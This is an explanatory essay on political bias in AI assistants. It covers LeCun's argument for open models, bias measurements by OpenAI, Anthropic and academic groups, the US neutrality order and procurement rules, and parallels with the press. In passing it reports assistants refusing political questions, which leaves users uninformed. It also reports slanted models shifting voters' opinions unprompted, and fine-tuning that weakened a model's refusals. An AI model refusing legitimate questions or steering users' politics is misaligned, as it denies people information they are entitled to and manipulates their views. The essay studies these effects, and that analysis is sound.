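Assistants built on separate base models wouldn't necessarily differ either. The 21 models in the Meta study came from many developers and still had similar values. Variety seems to depend at least as much on whether people deliberately make assistants different as on how many base models there are.

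### Who supplies the open models?

The supply of strong open models has proved less secure than LeCun suggested in 2024. Meta has become less open, and Chinese laboratories now lead the field. People can keep using the versions of Llama they have downloaded, but they can't make Meta release a better one. Christopher Nguyễn, one of Project Tapestry's organisers, told the Paris workshop that partners needed protection against a supplier that changes its business model and withdraws what others depend on.

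A community that wants to avoid the assumptions of Californian companies may therefore have to start with a Chinese model, as the Egyptian test did. Perplexity's retraining of R1 shows that the community need not accept Chinese censorship. But a refusal to answer is easy to notice, and the community would find it much harder to correct a subtle slant or an omission that it didn't know was there.

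LeCun also predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the "vast majority" of AI systems would be built on open platforms, and called this the inevitable direction of history. He may well be right about the number of systems, since developers had derived tens of thousands of models from Llama alone by the end of 2024. But the most popular assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini, both run on closed models, so his forecast looks much worse if we count users.

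How many people use each system matters more for his comparison with the press. A country with thousands of newspapers would not have a diverse press if nearly everyone read the same two. Many of the systems built on open models are also irrelevant to disputes about bias. LeCun's examples included a tool that lets a publisher's customers ask questions about its books, and Metamate, which answers Meta employees' questions about the company. Sarvam is likewise aiming its platform at banks, government bodies and startups.

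### The risk of misuse

The main objection to open weights is that people who download a model can remove its guardrails, and its developer can't stop them. This risk is hard to separate from the benefit, because the freedom that let Perplexity remove political censorship from R1 also lets others remove limits that protect the public.

When Fridman raised the example of biological weapons, LeCun replied that a growing number of studies had found that language models don't really help someone who already has a search engine and a library. He also said that instructions are only a small part of the problem, and that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen before they built one that worked. He thought countries also avoid biological weapons because they can't protect their own populations from them.

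LeCun's first reply depends on how capable the models are, and they have improved greatly since 2024. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This precaution does not prove that the model would have helped them, but it means that a leading developer would no longer rely on the assumption LeCun had made a year earlier. His point about practical skill is stronger, though a model that can help someone work out why an attempt failed offers more than a list of instructions.

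LeCun didn't explain to Fridman what would stop people from removing the minimum guardrails he wanted. Guardrails can also weaken by accident. In one run that jneums describes, the assistant version of Qwen refused every harmful request in a small test before the extra training on Arabic articles, and 88% of them afterwards. LeCun was willing to accept some risk because he considered the concentration of power in a few companies a much bigger danger than any other.

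## Are many differently biased assistants better than one that tries to be fair?

For most people, one assistant that tries to be fair is probably better than a choice of slanted ones, as long as they can leave if they stop trusting it. People often choose assistants that agree with them, whereas a balanced answer shows them the other side. But whoever runs a single assistant decides what counts as fair, and rival assistants are some protection against a bad decision.

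LeCun went further on the Lex Fridman Podcast, calling diversity "the only solution that I see". But a single assistant could satisfy many more people than it does now, even if it could never satisfy everyone.

### Ways to make one assistant fairer

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, seven of which apply to a single assistant.

| Technique | What the assistant might do | Main cost |
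|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss it | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Mention that the voting age is 18 in most countries and 16 in Austria | The user gets no real answer, and may take the fact as an endorsement |
| Presenting all reasonable views | Explain that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, but also that they have little experience of adult life | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and answers become long |
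| Labelling the answer | Argue for 16, and add that this view is more common on the left | The argument may persuade even people who read the label |
| Treating all users alike | Give a student activist and a retired conservative the same answer | The answer ignores what each of them wants, and may still be slanted |
| Mirroring the user | Argue for 16 to the activist and for 18 to the conservative | Each hears their own opinion back |
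| Labelling the system | Answer as usual, while its maker publishes a description of its leanings | The leanings remain |

An assistant that refuses one side's questions more often than the other's is biased overall, even if each refusal seems harmless. Refusals could also keep people from learning their rights.

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control they give the user. Every technique that passes on either safety or control fails on the other. This is because Fisher and colleagues count political influence as a possible harm, and a user who is free to ask for a one-sided argument may be swayed by it.

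A developer can use different techniques for different questions. Someone who asks where to vote needs a plain answer, and nobody needs a balanced discussion of whether slavery should exist. "Who is the best president?" has so many defensible answers that Fisher and colleagues suggest avoiding it. Questions such as whether humans are causing climate change are harder, because some people consider them settled and others open. LeCun's claim applies here too, since people who agree that contested questions deserve balance can still disagree about which questions are contested.

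In 2025 Fisher and colleagues tested which techniques ten models, all now old, were using. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99% of its answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98% and Llama 3.3 in 92%. DeepSeek's R1 did so in only 69%, and in 21% it took a side without acknowledging it. When asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer, Claude still gave several viewpoints 69% of the time and R1 77%.

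GPT-4o came closest to what the researchers wanted, but it also classified all the models' answers, including its own. Two people who checked a sample agreed with its classifications 75% of the time on average, and only half the time on human rights. A model can also mention several viewpoints without treating them equally. Americans saw a left-leaning slant in most companies' models around this time, even though most of the models in this test nearly always gave more than one view.

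### How companies measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, but they define it differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. In the questions about the US border, one user complains about "racist border militarization", another believes the country is "being invaded", and the other three ask more calmly. An answer loses marks if it dismisses the user's viewpoint, inflames the user's feelings, presents political opinions as the model's own, covers one side better than the other, or refuses to answer without a good reason.

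A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than calm ones, particularly charged questions from the left. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers did not score zero, which fits LeCun's view that nobody can remove all bias.

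OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If only one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% overall could mean that 10% of the political responses were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines fairness as giving equally good help to both sides. Anthropic tested for this with 1,350 pairs of requests, including one about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

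In Anthropic's test, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and two Claude models scored 95% and 94%. Anthropic considered these four results similar. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. However, Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their standing instructions, and Gemini and GPT-5 without any. It found that such instructions can make a noticeable difference, so GPT-5's score may understate how even-handed ChatGPT was.

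The results for Grok depend heavily on how researchers define fairness. It did very well on Anthropic's test, yet Americans who rated the major models of late summer 2025 saw Grok as leaning furthest left. Both results can be right, because an assistant could write equally persuasive essays for two parties and still favour the left when someone asks an open question about policy.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, got a third result by pressing models to take a position. They gave eight models role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over sports and gender in which the user's daughter is afraid to speak up. Three judges (versions of Grok, GPT and Claude) scored the responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left), although models from all three families were also being tested. Grok averaged −8, which was not statistically different from zero, while the other seven each averaged between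 +25 and +39. The researchers may have tested different versions of Grok, and they also measured different things.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to companies using their own models to decide what counts as biased. He argues that a model may be unable to detect a bias it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust a company that evaluates its own models for bias. He also reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

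Anthropic partly anticipated this objection by using GPT-5 as a second grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness ratings, while agreement in a similar exercise with human graders was 85%. But graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Khetan and Khetan gave their three judges an answer meant to be balanced, as a check, the average score was 15.5, which is mildly left-leaning, and the judges barely differed. Either the answer leaned left or the judges shared a bias, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

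### Meta's aim for Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist, it said its goal was to remove bias from its models. It said leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. A year earlier, LeCun had told Fridman that an unbiased system was impossible. He had also agreed, "basically", that companies should do as little fine-tuning as possible after training a base model.

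The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Explaining both sides is one of the techniques Fisher and colleagues recommend, and LeCun could support it as an improvement without thinking it would satisfy everyone. Meta's stated goal of removing bias is harder to reconcile with his view.

Llama 4 scored lowest for even-handedness in Anthropic's test and had the highest refusal rate, at 9%. That suggests Meta was still some way from its goal, although the exact score is uncertain. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

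### The US government's standard

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sets a neutrality standard for language models the federal government buys. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), refers to a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, but does not name Gemini. The order does not apply to assistants that companies sell to the public.

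Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The order therefore leaves some room for a model with a slant if its maker discloses that slant.

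The order's demand for accuracy would rule out Gemini's images of German soldiers of 1943, and few people would object. Its demand for neutrality is more contentious because its only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which has much more support on the left than on the right. Supporters think the order corrects a bias that developers introduced, while critics think the government has taken a side and called it neutral, so LeCun's point about companies applies equally to governments.

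That December, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents about a model and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for bias test results, or about changes a vendor has made to satisfy a foreign government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies don't have to apply these requirements to free open-source models, but they should check such models before using them.

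OMB did not set a neutrality test or a score that models must reach. Hickok (2026) criticises it in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Hall makes much the same complaint about the companies.

The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and agencies are still working out the details. In *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), the Energy Department told its contracting staff how to apply the guidance. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted its own contract terms for AI. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

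GSA made some of the changes industry had asked for and issued terms for new contracts at the start of October 2026, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the date the terms would take effect. Formal rulemaking is still to come. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials its own guidance on the two principles later in October.

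### When would many biased assistants add up to something fair?

LeCun's remedy closely resembles what Fisher and colleagues call "neutrality through diversity". They take the idea from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that the best ideas win through open competition. Each assistant may be biased, but people can combine what they learn from several or choose the one that suits them. This works only if the assistants really differ and users know how each one leans. To end up with a balanced view, people must also compare assistants rather than stay with one.

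Fisher and colleagues count a set of models as diverse enough when the variance of their answers is above some threshold. Variance measures how far the answers are from their own average, so it can be higher for a one-sided group than for one that represents both sides. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), three assistants at −10, −5 and 0 have a variance of 16.7, although none of them is on the right. Three assistants at −4, 0 and +4 represent both sides but have a variance of only 10.7. Variance also doesn't account for how many people use each assistant.

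Models are not yet varied enough for this remedy. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models had a liberal bias. Seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* still leaned left in 2026, although the judges' own bias may account for part of that.

People also need to know how each assistant leans. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on economic and social questions, with separate versions for different countries and languages. The label could also describe the training data and the people who rated the answers. They admit that deciding what to measure is political. A government, for example, could make companies report how much a model supports the country's current leader. An independent charity would be harder to control but might lack the money or authority to do the job.

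### What the history of the press suggests

LeCun's comparison with the press leaves out the long period in which many journalists tried to be neutral. Hall describes this history in *AI's Political Architecture*, drawing on work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics advertised their connection to a party. During the 20th century, printing became cheaper, journalism became a profession and newspapers began to compete by offering neutral facts as well as opinions.

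This history gives LeCun some support, because neutral reporting grew out of a competitive press. It also suggests that variety and neutrality are compatible. If people prefer unslanted answers, as some surveys suggest, competition could lead to more assistants that try to be fair rather than more partisan ones. But cable television, talk radio and the internet later brought back a good deal of partisan news, so competition doesn't always have that effect.

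From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required American radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. This was partly because broadcast frequencies were limited, so the market couldn't guarantee that people would hear every side. The Federal Communications Commission abolished the doctrine in 1987, arguing partly that Americans by then had plenty of other sources.

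LeCun's argument also starts from scarcity, since he thinks only a few companies can afford to train good base models. The government responded to scarcity in broadcasting by demanding balance from the few stations that existed. LeCun would rather end the scarcity by letting everyone build on the same models. Demanding balance may also discourage discussion. Many people believe the Fairness Doctrine led stations to avoid controversial subjects altogether, and an assistant that refuses political questions has the same fault.

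Assistants also differ from newspapers in ways that weaken the comparison. Hall points out that people treat AI as an adviser, which may make them more open to its political cues, and that they can't easily see the assumptions behind its answers. Rival newspapers can criticise an article because all its readers get the same text, but an assistant answers each user privately, and nobody else may ever see the answer.

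### Would people only listen to assistants that agree with them?

Fridman worried that left-wing and right-wing voters would each have their own model, which might "divide us even more". LeCun replied that his shared minimum of guardrails would make systems "non-dangerous and non-toxic".

Minimum rules would help with dangerous instructions but do little to answer Fridman's worry. Two assistants could both follow them while one told its users that immigration was ruining the country and the other said that only bigots had concerns about it. Users might also hear less from people outside their own community as their assistant matched that community more closely.

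Some evidence suggests that people would sort themselves this way. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views, and most participants in the experiment on political bots chose one that leaned their own way. People also rate balanced answers highly, but they may still choose an assistant for its politics.

Slanted assistants can also change people's opinions. In a 2024 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential election with one of three models. After five exchanges, the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. In another experiment, led by Jillian Fisher, both Democrats and Republicans moved towards a slanted model's position, even when the model leaned against their party.

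These experiments make it harder to rely on labels. Fisher and colleagues report that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. A label might help someone choose an assistant, but it wouldn't necessarily protect them from the assistant's bias afterwards.

The same findings can support either remedy. If most people use one assistant with a hidden slant, it may push them all in the same direction. If they use many assistants with different slants, the effects may partly cancel out across the country, but citizens may also move further apart. LeCun worried more about the first danger and Fridman about the second. Both experiments assigned people to a model and measured the effect soon afterwards, so they can't show what happens when people choose an assistant and talk to it for years.

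### Combining the two remedies

An assistant could give balanced answers by default and argue for one side only when a user asks it to. People who disliked how it balanced its answers could switch to another assistant whose leanings are published. This avoids the main problem with mirroring, which is that the assistant guesses a user's politics and starts agreeing with them.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to be objective by default while leaving the user in control. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. The US executive order also permits partisan answers when the user asks for them.

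Hall likes the idea of a company offering several models with different political views, because people would feel less coerced if they had a choice. But he told Harrison that this could add to concerns about echo chambers, and asked whether it was good for people to choose an AI for its values and then hear from it only what they already believed. A balanced default would reduce that risk, since people would have to seek out a one-sided assistant.

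However, letting users choose among political views offered by one company would not address LeCun's main concern, because the company could still decide which views to offer, withdraw one under government pressure or change all of them at once. An open-weight model gives people an alternative that its developer can't take back. Even if most people never use it, a company has more reason to keep its own assistant fair when its customers can switch.
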